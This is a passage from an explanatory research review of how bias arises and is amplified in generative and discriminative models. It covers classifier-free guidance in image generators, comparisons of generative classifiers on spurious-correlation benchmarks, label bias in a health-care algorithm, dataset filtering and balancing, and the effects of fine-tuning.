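where p(group) is the group's share among all images, whatever the prompt. Take the prompt "engineer" with 75% men, equal overall shares of men and women, and w = 1:

- men: 0.75² ÷ 0.5 = 1.125
- women: 0.25² ÷ 0.5 = 0.125

The ratio is 9 to 1, so a 75/25 split becomes 90/10. At w = 2, the ratio would be 27 to 1, or about 96/4.

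The overall shares matter as much as the prompt's own split. In the table, the prompt's split stays at 75/25 and the strength stays at w = 1.

| Men/women among all images | Men/women among guided engineers | Effect on the 75/25 split |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 90/10 | amplification |
| 75/25 | 75/25 | reproduction |
| 90/10 | 50/50 | dampening |

In the last row, women make up a larger share of engineers than of the whole collection, so being a woman counts as typical of engineers and the formula increases women's share. Real web collections are probably closer to the first row. With the slight male majority that Girrbach and colleagues found in LAION-400M, the formula would give a split of about 88/12 among engineers.

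Real samplers follow this formula only approximately, partly because it treats each group as a single block, while guidance acts on whole images. A deeper reason is that guidance adjusts the noisy distribution at each step, which gives a different result from adding noise to the adjusted distribution. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) proves with simple examples that samplers can miss the formula's distribution for this reason. It compares two standard samplers, DDPM, which adds fresh noise at each step, and DDIM, which doesn't. The two produce the same distribution without guidance, but with guidance they differ from each other and from the formula. In one example with w = 1, the formula reduces the variance of the output from 1 to 0.67, while DDPM reduces it to 0.58 and DDIM to 0.50, so both remove more variety than the formula predicts.

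Later work found similar departures in other settings. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proved that in some cases strong guidance pushes samples to the edge of what fits the prompt, away from the most typical examples. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) found that the output of models that fill in masked pieces of data departed from the formula at every positive guidance strength it tested, even when the calculations were exact.

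Guidance may also create a skew where there was none. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, selected prompts for which FLUX-Klein-9B, a large image generator, produced two variants about equally often without guidance, such as an animal facing left or right. Under the guidance formula, an even split should stay even at any strength if the variants are also equally common overall. In the experiment, however, one variant became more common as guidance increased. As the team's theory had predicted, it was the variant that the model produced when the starting noise had lost its coarse structure. The theory also predicts a limit to this effect, and some variety remained at the highest strengths. The experiment tested poses and colours, so gender and race may not behave in exactly the same way.

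### One model under many settings

Roos and colleagues, who kept their trained models fixed, tested guidance and two other sampling settings. They used three small datasets with a known skew:

- Biased MNIST contains handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, and each digit usually appears with its own colour. In the main version, this was true of 90% of images.
- Multi-Color MNIST has separate colours on the left and right halves of the background, so it contains two skews of different strength.
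- BFFHQ contains faces in which 95% of the young people are women and 95% of the old people are men, though some of the experiments list the figure as 99.5%.

They also generated images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 from the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", and a vision-language model labelled the people in them as male or not. The bias score was the share of images that followed the expected pattern, such as a digit on its usual colour or a male lawyer.

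Stronger guidance raised bias on BFFHQ and on a two-digit version of Biased MNIST. The share of pattern-following images was lower than in the training data at low strengths and with few steps, and higher at high strengths. On the ten-digit version, a strength of 12 made the colours of digits 0 to 5 more dominant, but the grey that went with the digit 9 disappeared. Grey is close to the average of all the colours, and guidance pushes images away from the average. The same logic applies to the last row of the table above, where guidance reduced a majority.

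More denoising steps also raised bias. In Stable Diffusion's pictures of lawyers, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased, so women went from about one picture in 20 to one in 77. The image-quality score soon stopped improving, but the share of men kept rising. Roos and colleagues had no figure for lawyers in the training data, so this result doesn't show whether the model amplified the bias it learned. On two-digit Biased MNIST, the bias score rose from 0.46 to 0.74 with more steps. The figure's caption gives a score of 0.995 for the training data. If that is right, the output was far less biased than the data at every number of steps tested.

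The third setting was the amount of fresh noise that the sampler adds along the way. More noise increased bias on Biased MNIST and on both the left and right colours of Multi-Color MNIST, although Roos and colleagues had expected it to produce more rare images. Their explanation is that most paths from noise to image lead to a majority image, so a random jump between paths will usually land on one of those. The added noise affected bias mainly in the middle of sampling, when the background colour was taking shape, and had little effect when the image was still almost pure noise or nearly finished.

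The settings also interact. In the small models, the number of steps affected bias only when the sampler added noise, but in Stable Diffusion it affected bias even without noise. On BFFHQ, the number of steps had no clear effect with the original DDPM procedure. A user of these models could lower bias by reducing guidance, taking fewer steps or adding less noise, though Roos and colleagues found that these changes never removed it entirely.

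### Separating the model from its use

An auditor can measure the trained model's own contribution by switching off guidance and truncation, setting the temperature to 1 and using enough sampling steps. Any remaining gap between the output and the data comes from the model. In the experiments on faces, this gap was too small to detect for StyleGAN2-ADA, about one point for clear-cut attributes in a large diffusion model, and almost 13 points in the deepest network that Hakemi and colleagues trained. Even a one-point gap could matter if later models train on the output.

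Temperature, truncation and guidance are applied when the model is used, so they would change the proportions in its output even if it had learned its data perfectly. At w = 1, the guidance formula adds 15 percentage points to men's share among engineers, more than any of the trained models above added on its own.

It is harder to tell whether the effects of step count and added noise come from the model or from the sampling procedure. Bradley and Nakkiran's result implies that, without guidance, added noise makes no difference for a perfect model that takes very small steps. If noise does make a difference, the error must come from the model or the step size, and the noise only exposes it. Roos and colleagues suggest that a run with very many steps comes closest to what a model has learned. On that view, a run with few steps hides some of the model's bias.

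In well-fitted image generators, most of the bias amplification probably comes from how people use them, most likely from guidance. The evidence comes mainly from small datasets and face collections, since nobody has run the same test on a commercial generator. Users can't simply turn guidance off, because the pictures would get worse and follow the prompt less closely.

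## Which objective inherits more bias when both are trained on the same data?

Researchers can compare the two objectives directly by giving a generative model a classifier's job. A generative classifier learns p(input | label), for instance what photographs of blond people look like and what photographs of everyone else look like. For a new photograph x, it applies Bayes' rule and picks the label y with the highest value of

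p(x | y) × p(y)

where p(y) is how common the label is. A standard classifier can train on the same photographs and take the same test, so any difference in their errors has to come from the models.

Diffusion models don't output p(x | y), the probability of an image given its label, so Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) approximated it in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. They added random noise to the test image 100 times, had the model predict the noise under each label, and chose the label with the smallest error. For text, they trained a language model with a label marker in front of every comment. To classify a new comment, they tried each marker and chose the one that made the words most likely.

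If both models learned their data perfectly, the objective would make no difference. Bayes' rule would turn the generative model's probabilities into exactly those of the standard classifier, including any reliance on gender. Any gap between them must therefore come from imperfect learning. Early theory on simple linear models, cited in *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), found that generative classifiers need fewer examples than standard ones but make more errors once data is plentiful.

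### Accuracy on the worst group

A common test uses the celebrity photographs in CelebA, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spuriously correlated attribute. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training set has 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. Men make up under 6% of the blond people but 48% of everyone else. A model could get every blond man wrong and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy.

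CivilComments is a collection of online comments that people have rated as toxic or not. *WILDS* (2020) turned it into a benchmark and defined 16 groups, one for the toxic and one for the non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. Jo and colleagues found that 31% of training comments that mention Black people are toxic, compared with 9% of those that mention Christians. A model may therefore learn to treat the word "Black" as a sign of toxicity.

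### Results in favour of generative classifiers

Li and colleagues compared generative classifiers against standard training and against three methods meant to reduce reliance on spurious correlations. They trained all the classifiers from scratch and chose settings without using group information.

Besides CelebA and CivilComments, the comparison includes three benchmarks that don't involve social groups. Waterbirds contains pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. FMoW contains satellite images from different regions and years, and Camelyon contains tissue slides from several hospitals. The "hard test" in the table is worst-group accuracy, except for Camelyon, where it is accuracy on slides from a new hospital.

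| Benchmark | Average: standard training | Average: generative | Hard test: standard training | Hard test: best non-generative method | Hard test: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |

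The generative classifier did best on all five hard tests, but its two smallest leads over the best alternative were on the benchmarks about people. On CelebA the lead was half a point. The validation set contains 182 blond men, and half a point in a group that size is about one photograph. On CivilComments, the classifier's average accuracy fell by almost 11 points. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that 88.7% of the training comments are non-toxic, so a program that labelled every comment non-toxic would have a higher average than the generative classifier.

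Li and colleagues tested whether model size or pretraining could instead explain the image results. Their diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest standard network had 26 million, but larger standard networks did no better on Waterbirds. The diffusion model also worked on images compressed by a network pretrained on other data. When they replaced that network with a simple statistical method, the Waterbirds score dropped from 79.4% to 61.7%, while the Camelyon score rose. The pretrained network therefore explains some of the diffusion model's lead on Waterbirds, but most of the lead remains.

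Training from scratch makes the comparison of objectives fairer, but it puts standard classifiers at a disadvantage, since in practice they usually start from a pretrained network. With such a network and a small validation set with group labels, Jo and colleagues reached about 90% worst-group accuracy on both Waterbirds and CelebA, even after deliberately corrupting a tenth of the labels in the rare groups.

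### Why modelling the whole input might help

A standard classifier only has to get the label right. If water in the background gives the right answer for 95% of waterbirds, the model soon becomes confident about those pictures, and they stop contributing much to training. It can then memorise the few exceptions without learning what a waterbird looks like. A generative model has to account for the bird as well as the water, so it can't rely on the background alone.

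Li and colleagues found some support for this on CivilComments by measuring how strongly each comment affected the model's updates during training. In the standard classifier, the effect of majority comments soon vanished, while the effect of toxic comments about Black people started high and then declined. In the generative classifier, both effects stayed at a similar level throughout.

However, learning every feature doesn't determine how much weight each one gets in the decision. To study this, they built artificial data with a label y of +1 or −1 and three types of feature:

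- a core feature, which follows a bell curve around y with standard deviation σ
- a spurious feature, which equals y × B in 90% of cases and −y × B in the rest
- about a thousand noise features unrelated to the label

Linear discriminant analysis is a simple generative classifier that fits a bell curve to each label. At σ = 0.15, its average accuracy was similar to that of logistic regression, but it did almost equally well on majority and minority examples. It gave the spurious feature hardly any weight after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. At σ = 0.6, the generative classifier did worse, both on average and on the minority.

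The discriminant analysis formula shows why σ matters so much. When features are independent within each label, each feature's weight is the difference between its averages for the two labels, divided by its variance. For a typical example, the core feature then contributes 2/σ² to the decision, and the spurious feature contributes 1.6/0.36 ≈ 4.4, whatever B is. At σ = 0.15, the core feature contributes 89, so the spurious feature barely counts. At σ = 0.6, the core feature contributes only 5.6, and with unlimited data the classifier would be right on 99.9% of majority examples but only 63% of minority ones. A model with exact probabilities would get 84% of minority examples right, whichever objective had produced it.

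The generative classifier favours features that are consistent within a label, so it resists a spurious correlation only if the core feature is more consistent than the spurious one. Noise features also affect which classifier does better. In experiments with 32 training examples, strong noise led logistic regression to overfit, and the generative classifier had higher average and minority accuracy. With weak noise, logistic regression was more accurate on both measures. At intermediate noise levels, logistic regression had higher average accuracy and the generative classifier had higher minority accuracy, which is the pattern Li and colleagues saw on CelebA and CivilComments.

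### The opposite result

In the workshop paper *Generative vs Discriminative?* (2026), Kasa, Raavi and colleagues at Amazon reached nearly the opposite conclusion about text. They objected that earlier comparisons often changed the architecture along with the objective. They trained two small networks with the same procedure, a standard one with 17,410 parameters and a generative one with 18,440. The data was artificial and much like Li and colleagues', again with a spurious feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time.

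The standard network learned a nearly straight boundary based on the core feature. The generative network learned a distorted one that favoured the majority, and it failed when the team removed the spurious feature from the test data. It did worse than the standard network with small, medium and large training sets, and making the core feature more informative hardly helped it. As the team added noise features, its accuracy fell almost to chance, while the standard network lost little accuracy. The same ranking appeared with two small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.

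Kasa and colleagues agree with Li and colleagues that a generative model must account for the whole input, but they draw the opposite conclusion. In their view, the model learns the spurious feature as part of the input distribution for each label, so it assigns low probability to an example that breaks the pattern. A standard classifier can ignore features it doesn't need to predict the label.

Neither synthetic dataset shows which view is right in general. Kasa and colleagues argue that discriminant analysis has an unfair advantage over logistic regression because its solution can be calculated exactly instead of reached by gradual adjustment. But their own generative network models each feature as a single bell curve, given the features before it. This fits the spurious feature poorly, because that feature clusters around one value for 90% of a label's examples and around the opposite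 value for the rest. Discriminant analysis has the same limitation, yet it did well when the core feature was very reliable. How well a generative classifier resists bias seems to depend on how it fits the data, and large language and diffusion models can fit far more complicated distributions than either of these models.

The team then tested natural language. They used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to rewrite film reviews in Gen Z slang or mock-Shakespearean English. In the most skewed version, 90% of positive training reviews were in slang and 90% of negative ones were Shakespearean. The test reviews had random styles. Worst-group accuracy fell to almost zero for a generative classifier built on the language model GPT-2, and to about 27% for BERT, a language model often used for standard classification. The gap widened steadily as the link between style and sentiment grew stronger. This seems a particularly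 hard case for generative scoring, since style affects nearly every word and sentiment may depend on only a few. (Still, background covers much of a Waterbirds picture, and the generative classifier coped well with that.)

### Two rankings on the same comments

The clearest conflict is on CivilComments. Both teams also tested models that train on the whole text but classify in one pass. The label comes after the comment instead of before it, so these models learn to predict the words and then the label. To classify a comment, they predict only the label and don't compare how likely the text is under each label. The table gives Kasa and colleagues' results for their largest models trained from scratch.

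| Objective | Li and colleagues: average / worst group | Kasa and colleagues: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the label only | 91.4% / 35.7% | 91.9% / 42.2% |
| Predict the text, then the label in one pass | 91.7% / 35.4% | 92.1% / 54.0% |
| Predict the text given the label | 79.8% / 61.4% | 90.0% / 36.7% |

Li and colleagues found that learning the text as well as the label made a difference only when the label came first. Kasa and colleagues found that, of three models, the one-pass model performed best and the full generative classifier performed worst. Their other one-pass model, which fills in a hidden label, scored 44.2%. With pretrained networks, however, the one-pass GPT-2 scored 40.6%, below BERT's 44.8%.

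Architecture can't explain the reversal. Li and colleagues used one architecture for all three of their rows, and Kasa and colleagues' two lower rows both use the GPT-2 design. Architecture does affect the size of the gap, since Li and colleagues' standard classifier scored 53.3% with a BERT-like network and 35.7% with the one in this table. Pretraining doesn't explain the reversal either, because every model in the table was trained from scratch, and BERT stayed ahead of the generative GPT-2 after pretraining. The strength of the correlation doesn't explain it, because both teams used the same comments. Noise features had opposite effects in the two sets of artificial data, but they don't explain the reversal in the text models, because both teams' comments contained the same irrelevant words.

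A more likely explanation is how readily each model labels a comment toxic. In *WILDS*, a standard classifier scored 92.2% on average and 56.0% on its worst group. Training the same network on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments lowered the average to 89.8% but raised the worst-group score to 69.2%. This 13-point gain exceeds the eight-point lead in Li and colleagues' main comparison and required no change of objective. Jo and colleagues likewise describe the imbalance in CivilComments as mainly between toxic and non-toxic comments. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) found that balancing the labels worked nearly as well as balancing the groups on CivilComments, but not on CelebA.

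Li and colleagues' procedure for text may have a similar effect. It chooses the label marker that makes the words most likely, which leaves out p(y), the frequency of each label. Non-toxic comments are almost eight times as common as toxic ones, so omitting p(y) makes the model much more likely to label a comment toxic. This would explain why average accuracy fell while worst-group accuracy rose. Kasa and colleagues also describe their rule as treating the labels as equally common, but their formula includes the probability of the label marker, which could reintroduce the frequencies. Their generative classifier's average of 90.0% suggests that it rarely predicted "toxic".

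The smallest generative model scored 88.6% on average and 0% on its worst group. A model that labels every comment non-toxic would get the same scores. It would miss all toxic comments, whoever they mention, so the 0% is no evidence of bias against a particular group, though the paper describes it as a complete failure on the hardest demographic subgroup.

The teams also chose their final models differently. Li and colleagues used accuracy averaged equally over the two labels, which favors models that find toxic comments. Kasa and colleagues used a score weighted by how common each label is, which depends mostly on success with non-toxic comments. Such choices strongly affect results on these benchmarks. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) found that group information is more valuable for choosing a model than for training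 it. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) found that worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during long training under two common ways of balancing the labels, so the stopping point also matters.

A fair test would adjust the cut-offs until both classifiers flagged the same share of comments, then compare their accuracy on each group. Li and colleagues found that generative classifiers had better worst-group accuracy than standard ones with the same average accuracy, but they compared separate training runs without adjusting the cut-offs. Chance may also affect the results, because Kasa and colleagues used a single random starting point for their language models, and the worst-group figure for standard training in *WILDS* varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3.6 points.

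Later work has not resolved the conflict. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2026), in *Your VAR Model Is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, treat robustness as an established advantage of generative classifiers and try to reduce the amount of computation they need, which Li and colleagues call impractically high for diffusion models. Nobody seems to have rerun both CivilComments experiments under the same rules. For now, the Waterbirds results are the best evidence that the generative objective itself can reduce reliance on a spurious correlation, because balancing the labels did not help standard classifiers on that dataset. On CelebA, label balancing alone almost matched the generative classifier.

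### Classifying is not generating

A generative model can classify rare examples well, giving it high worst-group accuracy, and still reproduce the full skew of its training data when it generates. A model that had learned CelebA perfectly might recognise nearly every blond man it was shown, but about 94% of the pictures it generated of blond people would show women, because that is the share in the data.

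Li and colleagues give an argument that implies an even wider separation. Take a generative classifier p(x | y) and mix it with any other image generator, using the same mixture for every label:

λ × p(x | y) + (1 − λ) × p_other(x)

The second term is the same for each label, so it cancels when the labels are equally common, and the classifications don't change. But if λ is 0.01 and the other generator draws only men, at least 99% of the generated images will show men. The paper's diffusion model passed 90% accuracy on CelebA, averaged over the two labels, while its sample images still had obvious flaws. Later in training, an image generated from the same starting noise turned into a blond man, and the paper interprets this as a sign that the link between gender and hair was weakening. That is only one example, and the paper doesn't count how many men the model drew.

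*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) starts from the finding that diffusion models memorise spurious correlations, and proposes correcting this by fine-tuning an existing model towards a different target distribution. On real datasets, mostly tables and numerical summaries of other data, the correction significantly reduced the gaps between groups in classifiers that used the results.

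The results also don't transfer directly to chatbots that make decisions. When a user asks a language model whether a comment is toxic, the model predicts the answer from the text, as the one-pass models do, rather than comparing how likely the comment would be under each label. Li and colleagues suggest using that comparison for such tasks, but they tested only models they trained for classification.

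## How does the training data of the two kinds of model differ?

A classifier usually learns from a dataset built for one task, with a label on every example. A large generative model learns from a web crawl, a huge collection of text or images that software gathered with no particular task in mind. Researchers have used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to build both kinds of dataset, including LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images, and BIOS, a set of about 400,000 online biographies, each labeled with one of 28 occupations. For BIOS, they had to decide which occupations to include and what counts as the right answer. For LAION-400M, they mainly removed duplicates, low-quality entries and images that didn't match their captions.

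### When the label measures the wrong thing

An accurate label can still stand for the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people a year. The team had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. They could also see the algorithm's inputs, label and scores, and the patients' later health. Such access is rare for a commercial product.

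The programme was for patients with the greatest health needs, but insurance records don't include a figure for need, so the developer used each patient's medical costs over the next year as the label. The developer also left race out of the inputs. As a prediction of cost, the score treated Black and white patients about equally. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later medical costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

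Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach, and that doctors may treat Black patients differently or Black patients may trust doctors less. Because the score predicted cost, Black patients at the cut-off for automatic selection had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, while white patients had 3.8. The team then simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

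The usual measures of amplification would miss this problem, because they compare predictions with recorded labels, and here the two matched. More data of the same kind wouldn't help either, since it would only make the model's cost predictions more precise. Label bias may also explain the conflicting conclusions about COMPAS, whose label was rearrest.

Changing the label helped. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same inputs, each with a different label, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

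| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs captured | Share of all active chronic conditions captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The share of Black patients almost doubles from the first row to the last, but a developer who looked only at the two columns on the right could defend any of the three labels. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

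### Data without a task label

Pretraining on a web crawl uses no separate labels that could be wrong, because the model predicts the text or image itself. Bias comes from who appears in the data, who wrote about or photographed them, and what they appear with, such as the crime-related captions in LAION-400M. Captions work a little like labels, since an image generator learns from them which pictures go with "engineer". But people wrote them for website visitors, so they often differ from the prompts users type.

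Bias in a web crawl is harder to prove than bias in health-cost data. Obermeyer and colleagues could check patients' costs against their medical records, but there is no record of how often women should appear among the engineers depicted online, so an auditor has to choose a reference distribution first.

LAION distributes its web-crawled image datasets as links, and when Girrbach and colleagues downloaded LAION-400M in September 2022, about 9% of the images were no longer available. An audit may therefore cover slightly different data from the data a model was trained on.

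### What filters remove

Developers rarely train on an unfiltered web crawl. Before training the image generator DALL-E 2, OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (OpenAI, 2022) describes an unexpected side effect of such filtering. OpenAI had trained two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men.

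OpenAI compared the captions before and after filtering. The word "woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" only 6%. The company suggested that the web may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the filters themselves may have been biased. OpenAI had also set the filters to catch nearly all unwanted images, even if that meant many false alarms. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images broke no rule.

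These percentages don't fully explain the CEO pictures. If the two words had been equally common at first, the filters would have lowered the share of "woman" from 50% to about 48%. That change is too small to explain a shift from mostly men to nearly all men. Perhaps the filters removed more women from business pictures than from the rest, or guidance exaggerated a small change. OpenAI published no count for the prompt, so it is hard to tell.

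To repair the damage, OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight in training. Suppose a dataset has 100 cats and 100 dogs, and a filter removes 50 cats and 75 dogs. Counting each of the 25 remaining dogs twice restores the balance. For real images, OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate the probability P that an image came from the unfiltered data, and used the weight

P / (1 − P)

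An image with P = 0.8 counts four times. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values. But the method can only restore the skew of the original crawl, and it can't bring back a type of image that the filter removed completely. OpenAI made the filters less strict for the next version, and according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this reduced the model's bias against generating women.

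In this case, a classifier's mistakes became part of a generative model's training data, and the same can happen with text. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, trained a toxicity classifier that labelled a text consisting only of the word "gay" as toxic. A developer who cleaned a web crawl with such a classifier would delete harmless writing by and about gay people. A filter that favours formal prose would likewise remove more text in dialects seldom used in formal writing.

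### Does more data help?

Some hope that a larger web crawl will be more varied and so less biased. Most tests of this idea use CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP trains on a web crawl, as generative models do, but it can classify an image by choosing the caption that fits best.

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compared a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M with one trained on LAION-2B, which has about five times as many images. The models had to label photographs of faces as "human being" or as one of several insulting alternatives. With the larger dataset, the share of Black women's faces labelled "criminal" rose from 21.2% to 41.3%, and the share of all faces labelled "human being" fell from 18.6% to 9.4%. Few captions on the web describe a portrait as "human being", so the low rates alone are weak evidence of bias, but the change between the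 two models is stronger evidence.

In a larger follow-up study from 2024, summarised by Girrbach and colleagues, Birhane and colleagues tested 14 models. Moving to the bigger dataset made the label "criminal" 65% more likely for Black men and 69% more likely for Latino men in some large models, but made the label less likely in some small models.

The two datasets also differ in content, so these comparisons can't separate size from composition. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by varying the amount of training on data from a single source. More examples didn't reduce the models' general preference for "man" over "woman", and longer training strengthened their associations between gender and occupation. In Sarridis and colleagues' tests, the CLIP models trained on more data did have better worst-group accuracy, but a larger dataset evidently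 doesn't remove stereotypes that are common throughout the web.

### Balancing a crawl

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 CLIP models to test whether developers can balance a web crawl. They distinguished representation bias, a skew in how often groups appear, from association bias, a skew in what those groups appear with.

If 3% of the images of men and 1% of the images of women show pilots, the association bias for pilots is two percentage points.

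The balancing algorithm selected and weighted examples until men and women were equally common and gender was no longer correlated with occupation. Training on the balanced data reduced both the models' general preference for "man" and their gender stereotypes. The general preference depended mostly on the last data a model was trained on, even when balanced data made up only the final 10% of training. The stereotypes changed gradually with the total time spent training on balanced data, whether it came first or last. A developer who briefly retrains a finished model on balanced data may therefore correct how often it favours each gender but leave most of its stereotypes in place.

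Associations can also return indirectly. A model may connect pilots with men even if its data doesn't, because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried to remove such links by balancing gender against related items such as computers and briefcases. This further reduced the general preference for "man" but made balancing less effective for occupations, probably because the algorithm couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once. They conclude that balancing helps but isn't enough to make a model behave fairly in use.

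### Equal numbers, unequal quality

A model can serve one group worse even when its training data has equal numbers of examples from each group. *Are generative models fair?* tested this by training a variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses an image into a short code and learns to rebuild the image from it, on photographs of skin diseases. The photographs came from Fitzpatrick17k, a collection with 7,755 images of the two lightest skin types and 2,168 of the two darkest. The researchers trained models on sets of 1,668 images showing only light skin, only dark skin, or half of each, and repeated the experiment ten times.

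As expected, the models rebuilt images of dark skin more accurately when they had trained on more of them. But even when the training set was half dark skin and half light skin, the error was clearly larger for dark skin. Models trained only on dark skin also did slightly worse on dark skin than models trained only on light skin did on light skin.

Skin tone may not be the cause. In the study's few example images, the lesions on light skin have clear outlines, while those on dark skin are diffuse rashes, which might be harder to reproduce. The mix of specific diseases differed considerably between the groups, so the study couldn't separate the effect of disease from that of skin tone. It also measured how well the models reproduced existing images, not the quality of new ones. Still, it is a useful warning that a dataset balanced in one attribute can be unbalanced in others. Classifiers can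 have the same problem if a disease is harder to recognise in one group.

### Classifiers with both kinds of data

Many classifiers now learn from both kinds of data, because developers take a model pretrained on a crawl and fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller labelled dataset. Steed and colleagues investigated which dataset explains the final bias. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to predict occupations from BIOS biographies with the pronouns removed, and to detect toxic comments in Wikipedia discussions. Before fine-tuning, they measured bias by comparing, for example, the probabilities the model assigned to "he is a surgeon" and "she is a surgeon". After fine-tuning, they compared error rates.

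Changing the pretrained model had little effect on the classifier's bias. Even with gender bias removed from the model's word representations, the classifier was 1.3 times more likely to recognise a surgeon from a "he" biography than from a "she" biography. Without pretraining, the pattern of bias across occupations was almost the same, with a correlation of 0.93. The make-up of the fine-tuning data predicted bias much better. A 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation went with a 6.5% rise in women's recognition rate relative to men's, while a large change in the pretrained model's bias went with a change of only 0.5%. In the toxicity task, pretraining mattered more, but still less than the fine-tuning data.

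Correcting the fine-tuning data hardly worked either. With equal numbers of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, the bias pattern stayed nearly the same. In the toxicity task, the team removed every mention of identity words such as "gay" and "Jewish". The pretrained classifier's bias pattern still had a correlation of 0.93 with the original, probably because the model had already learned from the web that people use some of these words as insults. Without pretraining, the correlation fell to 0.09, but a small number of mentions in the fine-tuning data was enough to bring the bias back.

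The pre-training and fine-tuning data reflect the same culture, and either seems able to produce the bias on its own. The fine-tuning data can therefore be the best predictor of the final bias, even though correcting that data leaves much of the bias in place. Steed and colleagues tested only two English classification tasks, and later studies of other models have reached different conclusions.

For image classifiers, correcting the fine-tuning data worked much better. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) fine-tuned a network on 1,024 celebrity photographs to detect bags under the eyes. Women made up 20% of the people who had them, and the model's false positive rate was 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. Raising women's share to 30% reduced the gap to 27 points with no loss of accuracy, and raising it to 40% reduced the gap to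 5 points with a small loss. They also compared a network pretrained to recognise gender with networks pretrained on other attributes. With 1,024 fine-tuning images, the gender network led to more bias on only four of 11 tasks, and with enough fine-tuning data its disadvantage disappeared. Perhaps images were easier to correct because the celebrity portraits are so uniform, while a biography can suggest gender through many words.

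Other tests also found a strong effect of fine-tuning:

- *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) again found that bias in the fine-tuning data mattered more than bias in the pretrained model.
- *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) fine-tuned models to judge sentiment in Bengali. A different fine-tuning dataset could reverse the direction of a model's gender bias. But one dataset also pushed two pretrained models in opposite directions, one towards Indian and the other towards Bangladeshi identities.
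- Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, adapted 29 CLIP models to answer questions about images and write captions, and found no consistent link between bias before and after. The models' internal representations had become more alike during the adaptation. Their measurements were also unstable, since one of the least gender-biased models overall was the most biased on pictures with guitars.

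*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reduced bias in a language model through an extra round of training, and the bias stayed lower after the model was fine-tuned on other tasks.

Pretraining matters most when there is no fine-tuning. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave four language models written instructions to decide which of two workers a pronoun referred to. For each occupation, they measured how much more often a model chose it for "he" than for "she", with and without the instructions. The two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher. The correlation stayed at 0.90 or higher when they added examples to the instructions, including ones that went against stereotypes. A high correlation is less surprising here than in the other studies, because the same model judged the same sentences each time.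 It also reflects the pattern of bias across occupations, not its size. In the largest Llama model, instructions reduced the average gap from 22% to 10%. Even so, a written instruction doesn't replace what a model learned from its crawl the way thousands of new labelled examples can.

### Shared problems and separate ones

Both kinds of model are prone to bias when a group is rare in the data, appears in misleading contexts or is harder to model. Badly chosen labels are mainly a problem for classifiers, but a similar problem can arise in generative models when developers train them on people's ratings of their answers.

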